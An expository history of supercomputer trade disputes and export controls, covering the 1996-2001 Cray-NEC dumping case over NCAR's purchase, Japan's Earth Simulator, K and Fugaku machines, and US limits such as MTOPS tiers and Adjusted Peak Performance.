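American negotiators complained more about prices than about formal bans. Japanese universities received budgets far below the list price of a supercomputer, and Japanese manufacturers offered them discounts of as much as 80 percent. Fujitsu and NEC could recover the money from their other businesses and gain a generation of engineers trained on their machines. Cray Research could not recover such discounts elsewhere because it had no other business. Japanese agencies also wrote specifications around machines they already had, or compared bids by theoretical peak speed, a measure that favoured Japanese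 designs.

In August 1987 the Japanese government agreed to publish its plans to buy supercomputers and to follow open procedures. It also bought two American machines that year, a Cray X-MP for a MITI research agency and an ETA-10 for the Tokyo Institute of Technology. But the agreement did not address discounts. In May 1989 the United States put supercomputers on a short list of Japanese trade barriers under the "Super 301" law, which threatened sanctions if negotiations failed.

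The second agreement, of June 1990, dealt with the causes more directly. Japanese agencies had to specify the performance they needed on real programs and budget a realistic price, and losing bidders could complain to a new review board. American companies sold more machines to the agencies afterwards, especially in 1993, when a stimulus budget paid for a burst of purchases.

The American public market was not open either. The Defense Department applied "Buy American" rules to the machines it paid for. In 1987 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped a plan to acquire an NEC SX-2 after the acting Commerce Secretary warned that the import might face anti-dumping duties. Japanese manufacturers sold a few supercomputers to American oil companies and almost none to public bodies.

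### NCAR chooses NEC

NCAR, the atmospheric research centre that had been Cray Research's first official customer, tested this arrangement in 1996. UCAR, the university consortium that runs the centre, wanted new computers for climate modelling. On 20 May it announced that it would negotiate a contract with Federal Computer Corporation, an American company offering NEC machines. Cray Research and Fujitsu had also bid.

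Nextgov's *Cray alleges dumping following $35M award to NEC* (1996) describes the deal as a five-year lease worth $35 million. NCAR would receive four NEC SX-4 computers with 32 processors each, one in the first year, one in the second and two in the third. Each 32-processor SX-4 had a peak speed of 64 gigaFLOP/s, four times that of the largest Cray C90.

NCAR had a fixed sum to spend, so the bidders competed on how much computing they would supply for it. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997), the NEC offer provided "considerably more computing capability" within the budget than Cray's. Nobody seriously disputed this, but Cray argued that NEC could make such an offer only by taking a huge loss.

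On 29 July 1996 Cray filed a petition alleging dumping, which in American law means selling imports at less than fair value. Two agencies must agree before the government can impose a duty. The Commerce Department decides whether the price is unfair and by how much, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injure an American industry or threaten to.

Cray put NEC's loss at $65 million and pointed out that NEC had sold similar 20-processor machines in Japan for $17 million to $23 million each. At those prices per processor, NCAR's 128 processors would have cost between $109 million and $147 million. The comparison gives some support to Cray's claim but somewhat overstates the gap, because computer prices fall quickly and NEC would not have delivered half the machines until the third year.

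NCAR needed money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for the purchase. The NSF's director said in its *Press Statement* (August 1996) that it would be "inappropriate" to approve the contract before the trade agencies had ruled.

### How the duty reached 454 percent

The Commerce Department calculates a dumping margin by comparing the price of the import with a "normal value". This can be the price of the same product in the exporter's home market or, if there is no comparable sale, the estimated cost of making it plus a profit.

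margin = (normal value − export price) / export price

A margin of 454 percent therefore means that the normal value of NEC's machines was 5.54 times the price offered. This is hard to reconcile with Cray's other figure. If the price was $35 million and the loss $65 million, the machines cost $100 million, less than three times the price. Both claims can be true only if NEC itself was to receive about $14 million, which is possible because the $35 million also covered American peripheral equipment and services from Federal Computer.

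NEC never supplied its own costs. It refused to answer the Commerce Department's questionnaire and asked for an independent "special master" to run the investigation. It had some reason to suspect bias. According to Tech Monitor, NEC alleged that Commerce officials had prepared a "Pre-decisional Dumping Analysis" with Cray and given it to the NSF on 20 May 1996, the day UCAR announced its choice and two months before Cray filed its petition. NEC asked the Court of International Trade to stop the investigation. The court delayed the preliminary ruling by a few weeks but refused to block it, and an appeals court rejected the claim of bias in 1998.

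When a company does not cooperate, American law lets the Department of Commerce use other available facts and choose ones that are unfavourable to the company. The department's *Notice of Preliminary Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997) states that it took the 454 percent figure from Cray's petition. Cray had calculated the export price from NEC's final offer and estimated NEC's cost from Cray's own recent costs of building similar machines.

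The department had to corroborate these figures where it could, and it confirmed the SX-4's specifications from an NEC brochure and the contract's value from public documents. Neither source shows what an SX-4 cost to build, which was the most important figure. NEC made the SX-4 with CMOS chips, the type used in ordinary microprocessors, while Cray's largest machine of the time, the T90, used faster, more expensive circuits that ran much hotter. If Cray based its estimate on the T90, the estimate was probably too high. NEC may still have been selling below cost, but the true margin is unknown, partly because of NEC's silence.

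Fujitsu's rate had an even weaker basis. The company had sold a four-processor machine to Western Geophysical, an oil exploration firm. It cooperated at first, but in May 1997 it missed a deadline for detailed cost data and withdrew. According to the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Final Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997), officials then relied on two published articles for a price of $2 million, which one of them gave as the list price. They compared it with Cray's estimate of the cost of NEC's machine, scaled down to four processors, and arrived at a rate of 173.08 percent. The department set the rate for all other Japanese manufacturers at 313.54 percent, the simple average of NEC's and Fujitsu's rates.

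The economist Patrick Messerlin, in *Antidumping in Supercomputers or Supercomputing in Antidumping?*, calls NEC's rate the highest in the history of American anti-dumping law. A more cautious department could have reached a far lower rate on the same evidence, but that would hardly have changed the outcome, because even a 100 percent duty would have ended NEC's chances in a contest for a fixed budget.

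### The injury ruling and the appeals

The International Trade Commission first had to decide which industry the imports might be harming. NEC and Fujitsu wanted it to consider all supercomputers. That definition would have included IBM, Silicon Graphics and other makers of parallel machines, and would have made a few Japanese sales look unimportant. Cray, the sole American manufacturer of vector machines, wanted the commission to consider only those.

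The commission agreed with Cray. Buyers used both kinds of machine in 15 of the 20 categories of work the commission examined, but many users had written their own programs, which might have to be rewritten to run on the other kind. This was a reasonable description of the market in 1997, but it meant that the commission was judging the health of a single company whose customers were gradually moving to a different technology.

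Even so, the commission found that Japanese imports had not yet injured Cray. Cray's revenue from the American government and its contractors had fallen by about $224 million between 1994 and 1995, after the Cold War ended. Some customers had moved to parallel machines, and the company had gone through an expensive restructuring. The commission found only a threat of future injury. It had details of five contests between Cray and a Japanese manufacturer, and in three of them the Japanese bid was much lower. Cray often won anyway, but the commission expected such bids to push down Cray's prices.

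NEC and Fujitsu appealed. In December 1998 the Court of International Trade accepted the definition of the industry but returned the rest of the decision to the commission, which had not shown that the imports, rather than Cray's other troubles, would cause the harm. In the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers From Japan (Views on Remand)* (1999), three commissioners upheld the finding and one dissented. The majority expected Cray's other problems to fade, arguing that government orders would not fall much further, the restructuring was over, and parallel machines competed mainly with vector systems costing under $1 million. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *NEC Corporation v. Department of Commerce* (1999) accepted this reasoning in December, though the judge noted that the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion.

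The forecast about parallel machines was wrong. They soon displaced vector machines in most of the market, at every price level, and Silicon Graphics sold the Cray business a few months after the court's decision.

### When the duties ended

The duty order took effect in October 1997 and applied for almost exactly three years. According to the Federal Register (2001), the government's official gazette, the Commerce Department decided on 3 May 2001 to revoke the order with effect from 1 October 2000, and promised to refund any duties collected on imports from that date on. The National Research Council gives a different account, in which the case kept Japanese companies out of the American market until the two sides signed a suspension agreement in 2003.

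Cray itself had asked for the change. On 27 February 2001 the company, by then under new owners and renamed Cray Inc., told the department that it no longer had an interest in the order. That same week it announced that it would sell NEC's vector machines in North America and that NEC would invest $25 million in it. The order had protected Cray by keeping those machines out.

### What NCAR lost

The NSF refused to approve the NCAR contract in late August 1997, a week after Commerce's final ruling. The NSF's *Press Statement* (1997) cited the need for "fair and open procurement practices". The NSF did not wait for the International Trade Commission, which had held its hearing only that week and did not report until October. UCAR's *What next for SCD?* (1997), from NCAR's own newsletter, wrongly says that Commerce and the Commission both ruled in August.

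The final order covered only contracts signed on or after 16 October 1997, because the commission had found a threat of injury rather than actual injury (Federal Register, 1997). If NCAR had signed in 1996, or even in the summer of 1997, NEC could have delivered the machines without paying the duty. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, and a signed contract might have led the commission to find actual injury. Still, it was the NSF's decision that stopped the purchase. USINFO (2001), a US government news service, notes as one of the oddities of the case that the disputed sale never took place.

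NCAR continued to use American machines. While it waited, it had installed a Cray C90 for climate modelling. UCAR's *A new C-90 arrives for climate modeling* (1996) reports that the NSF had also approved a smaller Cray with 20 processors for general use. In 1999 NCAR bought a parallel machine from IBM. Meanwhile, weather and climate centres in Canada, Australia and Europe were buying vector machines from NEC and Fujitsu.

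Climate models suited those machines well. Bill Buzbee, who ran computing at NCAR, explained in a letter printed in the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998) that the speed of an atmospheric model often depends on the speed of the computer's memory. NCAR therefore timed how fast a computer could copy data and fetch scattered numbers, as well as how fast it did arithmetic. Vector machines had much faster memory than parallel machines built from microprocessors.

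American modellers spent the following years dividing their programs among hundreds of processors. They would have had to do this eventually, because vector machines were disappearing, and some of the work was useful everywhere. For a few years, though, they probably ran coarser models, or fewer of them, than colleagues abroad.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, presented the case as typical of a system in which the Commerce Department upholds nearly every complaint. It wrongly reported that the commission had found actual injury. The case looks like poor industrial policy, because it delayed a public research centre for the sake of a manufacturer whose main problem was a change in technology. Cray's supporters could reply that the government needed at least one American maker of vector machines for its secret work. But the government could have paid Cray directly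 to develop them, as it had done with other companies, without restricting what climate scientists could buy.

### The Earth Simulator

Within five years NEC had built the world's fastest computer, the Earth Simulator, for climate research in Japan. The Japanese government began planning it in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference on climate change. It was designed to model the whole planet in enough detail to study global warming, storms and ocean currents, as well as earthquakes and the movement of rock inside the Earth. Three public agencies, for space, atomic energy and marine science, ran the project. Hajime Miyoshi, who had been responsible for the Numerical Wind Tunnel, led the design but died a few months before the machine was finished.

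The Earth Simulator began operating in Yokohama in March 2002. It had 640 nodes, each with eight vector processors that shared one memory. A single switching network connected every node to every other, so messages never had to pass through a third node. Each of the 5,120 processors had a peak of 8 gigaFLOP/s, which gave the machine a theoretical peak of 41 teraFLOP/s. It reached 35.9 teraFLOP/s on the HPL benchmark, 88 percent of its peak. The next machine on the list, the American weapons computer ASCI White, reached 7.2 teraFLOP/s.

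The Earth Simulator's speed on real programs was more impressive. A model of the global atmosphere ran at 26.6 teraFLOP/s, 65 percent of peak, a far higher share than American weapons codes usually reached. The model's cells were about 10 kilometres wide, while most climate models of the time used cells of 100 kilometres or more. Going from 100 kilometres to 10 takes about a thousand times as much computing power.

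Most of the difference came from memory bandwidth. Each of the Earth Simulator's processors could read or write 32 gigabytes a second, which was 4 bytes for every operation it could perform at peak. That was about five times the ratio for the Pentium 4 described earlier, so its processors spent far less time waiting for data.

Early reports put the Earth Simulator's cost at around $350 million, which the National Research Council corrected to $500 million. The council also estimated that clusters of ordinary processors were about ten times as cost-effective for programs that exchange little data between processors. The Earth Simulator was good value only for programs that these clusters ran badly, including climate models, which made up a small part of the market.

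### Alarm in Washington

The news surprised most American officials and computer scientists. Jack Dongarra, who helped compile the TOP500, told the *New York Times* that the United States had a "Computenik" on its hands, a reference to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. NEC had not kept the project secret, but few expected the machine to be five times as fast as its nearest rival.

The reaction came partly from politicians, who disliked losing first place. Many scientists and some officials were more concerned that the United States had stopped developing machines with fast memory because commercial buyers did not want them. The weapons laboratories had bought systems built from commercial processors, and the civilian agencies had done the same.

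In response, the White House set up a task force on high-end computing in 2003, which drew up a research plan for the federal agencies. In 2004 the Energy Department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to host a very large computer for civilian science. That November Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which authorised $165 million over three years for research and for facilities open to outside scientists. The act only permitted this spending, so the department still had to secure funding in each year's budget.

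DARPA's High Productivity Computing Systems programme was larger, though the agency had started planning it before the Earth Simulator was running. DARPA wanted machines that were easier to program and faster on real work as well as on the HPL benchmark. It narrowed the field from five companies to three, and in 2006 it awarded Cray $250 million and IBM $244 million to build prototypes. Cray turned its design into a successful commercial product. IBM planned to use its design in the Blue Waters machine in Illinois but withdrew in 2011 because of the cost, and Cray built Blue Waters instead.

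The Earth Simulator kept first place for two and a half years, until IBM's BlueGene/L passed it in November 2004. IBM had announced the Blue Gene project in 1999, before the Earth Simulator took first place, so BlueGene/L did not originate in the American response to it.

The National Research Council examined the American industry soon after the alarm began and concluded that the industry was not in trouble and that its competitive position was as good as at any time in decades. By the council's figures, American manufacturers' share of the market for the most powerful systems rose from 70 percent in 2000 to 88 percent in 2003. In 2003, they also made 94 percent of the technical computers that sold for more than $1 million.

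This does not quite answer the scientists' complaint. American companies dominated the market for parallel machines made of ordinary processors, but the council saw that a small number of important programs, mostly the government's, still needed custom hardware. Cray was the only American company still making vector machines, and it was financially weak. A government could reasonably pay for such hardware to serve a few of its own users, but that would not amount to rescuing an industry.

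Neely, writing from Livermore in 2014, compares a machine built only to be the fastest to a rocket with nowhere useful to go. The Earth Simulator is a poor example, since it gave its users what it was designed to provide. The comparison better fits some of the American reaction, because a higher rank on the HPL benchmark would have done little for climate scientists.

### The dispute over the K computer

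Japan began work on a successor in 2006. RIKEN, a national research institute, was to run the machine in Kobe, at a planned cost of about ¥110 billion. The first design combined a vector section from NEC and Hitachi with a section of conventional processors from Fujitsu. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, NEC and Hitachi withdrew because they could not afford their share of the development. Fujitsu continued alone with conventional processors, so Japan's national flagship was no longer a vector machine.

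In the same year a new government came to power and promised to cut waste. It held filmed public hearings at which panels questioned officials about their budgets. On 13 November 2009 a panel considered the supercomputer, for which the science ministry wanted about ¥27 billion in the coming year. Renhō, a member of parliament and former television presenter, asked what was wrong with being second in the world. The officials had based much of their case on regaining first place and had no good answer. The panel recommended something close to a freeze.

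Nobel laureates and university presidents protested, and a few weeks later the government restored most of the money, about ¥23 billion. It also changed its justification for the machine, which would now be the centre of a national network of computers open to researchers in universities and industry.

Renhō's question unfairly became famous in Japan as an example of a politician's ignorance of science. Being first is a weak reason to spend ¥110 billion, and the project's defenders later gave better reasons, such as drug design and earthquake simulation. But the panel was wrong to treat the machine as easy to postpone, because Fujitsu had already designed the processor, and a delay of a few years would have left it out of date.

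The machine, named K after *kei*, the Japanese word for 10^16, came first in 2011. It reached 10.5 petaFLOP/s, 93 percent of its peak. An American weapons computer overtook it in June 2012, but K was still the fastest machine in the world on the memory-heavy HPCG test in November 2016.

### Fugaku and FugakuNEXT

RIKEN and Fujitsu designed the next machine, Fugaku, around a set of scientific programs from fields such as weather, medicine and engineering. Fujitsu developed a new processor for it, the A64FX, which has 48 cores that use vector instructions and is packaged together with fast memory. Fugaku has no GPUs, so its arithmetic is somewhat slower, but users could run existing programs without rewriting them for an accelerator. The project cost about ¥130 billion, of which the government paid about ¥110 billion.

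| Machine | Led the TOP500 | Processors | Rmax | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 to June 2004 | 5,120 | 35.9 teraFLOP/s | 88% |
| K | June to November 2011 | 88,128 | 10.5 petaFLOP/s | 93% |
| Fugaku | June 2020 to November 2021 | 158,976 | 442 petaFLOP/s | 82% |

Researchers started using parts of Fugaku in April 2020, ahead of schedule, to study the coronavirus. Some of the best-known simulations tracked droplets from coughs in trains, offices and concert halls. Fugaku lost first place to Frontier in 2022 and never reached exascale in double precision. Its memory still compares well with that of newer machines. Fugaku runs HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on memory, at 3.6 percent of its HPL speed, compared with about 1 percent for El Capitan.

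The successor, with the working name FugakuNEXT, will depart from this design. RIKEN gave Fujitsu the contract for the basic design in 2025 and announced that August that Nvidia would design the GPUs. Fujitsu will supply the central processors. RIKEN plans to start operating the machine around 2030, within roughly Fugaku's power limit of about 40 megawatts.

It hopes to run some applications up to 100 times as fast as Fugaku does, but expects faster hardware to account for only a five- to tenfold gain. The rest must come from lower-precision arithmetic and from AI models that replace parts of a simulation, so researchers will have to change their programs much more than they did for Fugaku. Japan will also depend on an American company for most of the arithmetic in its national supercomputer, which it did not do for the Earth Simulator or the national machines that followed.

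## Export controls on computers before 2010

The United States and Japan fought over supercomputer sales, but they cooperated to keep the machines from hostile countries. Controls on computer exports long predated this cooperation. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western goods from strengthening the Eastern Bloc's militaries.

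Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Approval depended partly on politics, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government. The Ford administration let Control Data sell several computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled other sales, partly in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. The study found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained a fast Western computer during the Cold War. The most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 megaFLOP/s with ten processors, less than the peak of the Cray-1 a decade earlier.

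Personal computers made the rules for small machines unworkable, because manufacturers around the world were selling them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped requiring approval for the first of them. It still controlled fast computers, but the United States was no longer the only source. In 1984 the United States had agreed with Japan to restrict the ten or so fastest models by name. Manufacturers complained that the terms were secret and the decisions seemed arbitrary. When Congress demanded a public definition of a supercomputer, the Commerce Department proposed 160 megaFLOP/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1, then 12 years old. In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 MTOPS, using a measure that CoCom had adopted the year before.

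### India's two Crays

India was hard to classify under export rules written for the Cold War. It was outside the Eastern Bloc but bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union, had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1985 President Reagan promised to sell it advanced technology, and India asked for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150 hours.

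The United States and India spent a year arguing about safeguards. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. The Americans reportedly dropped both demands, but they would not supply the model India wanted, a Cray X-MP/24 with two processors. In October 1987 India accepted the one-processor X-MP/14 instead, in a deal worth $20 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In a parliamentary answer, the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), an Indian minister defended the choice by pointing out that the two models used identical processors. The smaller machine could therefore do the same calculations as the larger one in roughly twice the time at worst.

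The conditions of use restricted India more. The Cray went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Safeguards in this period could include 24-hour surveillance, limits on who could enter the room, and software that recorded what the computer did. They seem to have worked, since the *Times of India* complained in 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the machine for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

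India also ordered a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray Research built the $10 million machine, but the Bush administration argued about safeguards for two years, and India gave up in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old, and nobody else wanted the machine. Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), a *Washington Post* report, describes the computer standing in the factory with its covers off while the company used its circuits to test spare parts.

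Meanwhile, India had started building its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which produced the first PARAM within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the effort at 300 person-years and 370 million rupees, somewhat more than the price of one advanced Cray. India could not manufacture fast processors, so C-DAC combined Intel's i860 chips with transputers, British chips designed to exchange data with one another. A 64-processor version had a peak speed of 1.5 gigaFLOP/s. By 1995 C-DAC had installed more than 30 PARAMs, including some in Canada, Germany and Russia.

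Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had failed to get. This must compare theoretical peaks, since 256 PARAM processors would reach about 6 gigaFLOP/s and a single X-MP processor about 0.2. Buyers had to adapt their own programs to the PARAM. An engineer who had left C-DAC for Cray's new owner likened the PARAM to "a prototype" and the Cray to "a product". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that American officials rated the PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India had not let them test one.

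Cray Research's representative in Washington said the American government had created a competitor for the company. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that favoured strict controls, replied that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. Both had a point. India spent more than the price of a Cray on a machine that was harder to use, but it could use the PARAM for any purpose, including weapons, and it now had engineers who could build faster ones. Ten years after the cancelled sale, C-DAC had a PARAM that ran at one teraFLOP/s. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* notes that this machine used IBM processors, although American rules still limited which computers India could buy.

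### How officials calculated MTOPS

Licensing officers needed a measure they could work out from a computer's specifications, without running a program. CoCom's answer was Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American export regulations as they stood in 2001, sets out the calculation. In simplified form:

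1. Find how many millions of results each arithmetic unit can produce per second. For a unit that handles only whole numbers, take a third of its rate of addition.
2. Multiply that rate by 1/3 + (length of the numbers in bits)/96. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit.
3. Add the units together, starting with the fastest. The first counts in full, and a coefficient C reduces each of the others to allow for the losses that occur when units work together.

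If TP is the result of the second step for each unit, then:

MTOPS = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

C is 0.75 for units that share a memory. For units with separate memories that exchange data through special hardware, it is 0.75 up to the 32nd unit and falls in stages to 0.30 beyond the 256th, or lower if the connections are slow.

Ignoring its other circuits, a processor that completed 200 million 64-bit operations per second was rated at 200 MTOPS. Sixteen of these processors sharing a memory were rated at 200 + 15 × 0.75 × 200 = 2,450 MTOPS. A parallel machine with 256 of them and fast special-purpose connections was rated at 25,970 MTOPS, about half its theoretical peak. But the regulations did not allow exporters to add up processors joined by a local area network, the kind that connects computers in an office. Sixteen separate computers on such a network, each with one of these processors,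 were therefore still rated at 200 MTOPS, even if they were all working on the same problem.

Goodman and his colleagues thought the formula was about as good as a single simple measure could be, but two machines with the same rating could be useful for very different things. For example, the formula left out the amount of memory, and NASA had found that just over half of one set of test programs were too big to run on any of its workstations.

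### Country tiers and rising limits

The limit of 195 MTOPS was soon out of date. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete in the same year the governments agreed on the limit. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained that the company's workstations now exceeded it. The administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS but could agree with Japan only on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. CoCom dissolved the following month. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and let each member decide which exports to refuse.

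In January 1996 the United States replaced the single limit with four groups of countries.

| Tier | Main members | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | never |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related users, above 7,000 for others |
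| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | for practically any computer, and officials normally refused |

A company selling a 5,000-MTOPS computer to Russia now had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. The arrangement soon failed there. The American government had refused requests to supply Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that one of the computers requested was an IBM machine of only 780 MTOPS for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the ministry had obtained American machines anyway. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that they came from Silicon Graphics and IBM, and that IBM's Washington office denied knowing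 of any such sale. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO counted 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government then had ten days to object. Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only 180 days after reporting to Congress.

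Apple used this delay to advertise a new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, in the autumn of 1999. Its television commercial showed tanks surrounding the machine, and the voiceover claimed that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. Apple could sell the G4 freely in most of the world, but the law treated it as a high-performance computer because it rated more than 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple had to give notice of sales to the 50 countries in tier 3. The administration had announced a higher notification level in July, but the 180 days had not yet passed.

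The table shows how the limits rose. From 1996 onwards, the figures are the speeds above which a sale to a tier 3 country required a licence.

| Date | Military and weapons-related users (MTOPS) | Other users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
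| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The speed limit for computer exports in 2002 was almost a thousand times the 1991 limit. After August 2000 the government stopped setting separate limits for military users, although it could still block the sale of a computer of any speed to a weapons programme.

### When a limit can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a test for choosing a limit, based on three conditions: some important military work must require a fast computer, some hostile countries must be able to do that work, and it must be possible to keep such computers from them. A useful limit therefore has to lie above the speed those countries can already get and below the speed the work requires.

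The researchers set the lower bound at the performance of the fastest computer that manufacturers could not keep track of. In 1995 this was a type of server in which up to a few dozen processors shared one memory. A customer could buy a version small enough to fall under the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and later add processors without the manufacturer's help. Resellers handled many of the sales, and thousands of the machines were in use. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when a second-hand market had developed. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, which they expected to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000.

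For the upper bound, the study's researchers asked American military scientists and engineers for the smallest computer on which they could do each job. Many of the answers were below 1,000 MTOPS. The traditional reasons for the controls were nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, but the researchers concluded that countries could already get enough computing power to design a working nuclear weapon, and that codebreakers could do much of their work on networks of ordinary machines. The uses that remained above the lower bound were mostly conventional military work. One group, which included the development of underwater listening equipment, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, started at about 10,000.

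A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense in 1995, but the researchers forecast that the lower bound would pass the first group of uses in 1997 and the second before 2000. They expected new military uses to appear at higher speeds, so controls would still have something to protect. In a sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found that controls were still workable but much weaker than before. They struggled to name any use that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that controls could seriously delay.

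Clusters of ordinary computers were an even bigger problem, because none of their parts was easy to control. A laboratory could buy workstations from a dealer, connect them with standard network equipment and download free software that divided a program among them. The 1995 study mostly left clusters out of its lower bound because their connections were 10 to 100 times worse than those of a proper parallel machine, which made them a poor choice for weather models and similar programs. Leaving them out was reasonable at the time, but networks improved quickly. Once a cluster could do most of the work of a supercomputer, the speed foreigners could reach depended on how many machines they could afford, and limits on the speed of a single computer could not restrict it.

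### Auditors against industry

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the 1995 study when it raised the limits, and GAO objected that nobody had first assessed the danger. The government had asked the Stanford team to assess what other countries could do with fast computers, but the team described only American uses because it lacked the data. The Defense Department did not assess the threat because nobody had told it to. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military users at 2,000 MTOPS when the study described anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

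The Energy Department completed an assessment of the nuclear risk in June 1998, more than two years after the change. It found that faster computers could help China's weapons programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests that May had given them data to check their simulations against. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers. These findings make a stronger case for strict controls on China than on countries without a nuclear programme.

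GAO also doubted that the government could check what buyers did with their computers. An inspector could confirm that a machine was where it should be, but finding out what it calculated would take experts and a detailed search of its files. China did not allow inspections until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. By then, American companies had sent China at least 77 high-performance computers without individual licences.

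Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "available". GAO asked whether a buyer in a tier 3 country could get a comparable computer from a non-American company. It found that the buyer seldom could, because American firms dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and Russia, China and India built only a few slower machines. The Commerce Department called this a Cold War way of thinking and asked whether the buyer could get such a computer from anyone, including a reseller of American ones. The department's question is the better one, since a computer is equally useful to a weapons laboratory whoever made it. But the answer depends on how many machines get past the controls through dealers and second-hand sales, and neither the department nor the Stanford team had measured this. When GAO asked for cases in which a hostile country had illegally upgraded an American computer,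 the agencies offered none.

Manufacturers argued that controls cost them sales and encouraged foreign competitors. The available figures were not very precise. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the National Academy of Sciences that controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, but this covered all kinds of goods. Refusals were rare. In fiscal year 1995 the Commerce Department approved 395 licence applications for high-performance computers and denied one, and applicants withdrew the rest. Delays and licence conditions did more harm, as Cray Research found in India. Tier 3 countries bought only 5.5 percent of the high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997, although they would probably have bought more under looser rules.

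GAO was right that the government had raised the limits without enough evidence, but the companies were also right that the old limits could not last. By GAO's own figures, a 1998 personal computer rated about 408 MTOPS, so five together matched the level at which Congress required notice of a sale. A year later, a single Apple desktop exceeded that level. The critics' case was much stronger for the largest machines, which manufacturers sold in small numbers and usually installed themselves.

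### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States stopped using MTOPS. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the old formula overrated machines made of ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers. It had also become so complicated that experts disagreed about the results. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law the following April.

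The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), uses only 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications. If R is a processor's peak speed in teraFLOP/s and W is a weight for its type, then:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and the weighted speed is expressed in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The Bureau based the vector weight on the share of peak speed that real programs reached. Both weights look too high, since the Earth Simulator's atmospheric model ran at 65 percent of peak and American weapons codes ran at 15 percent or less.

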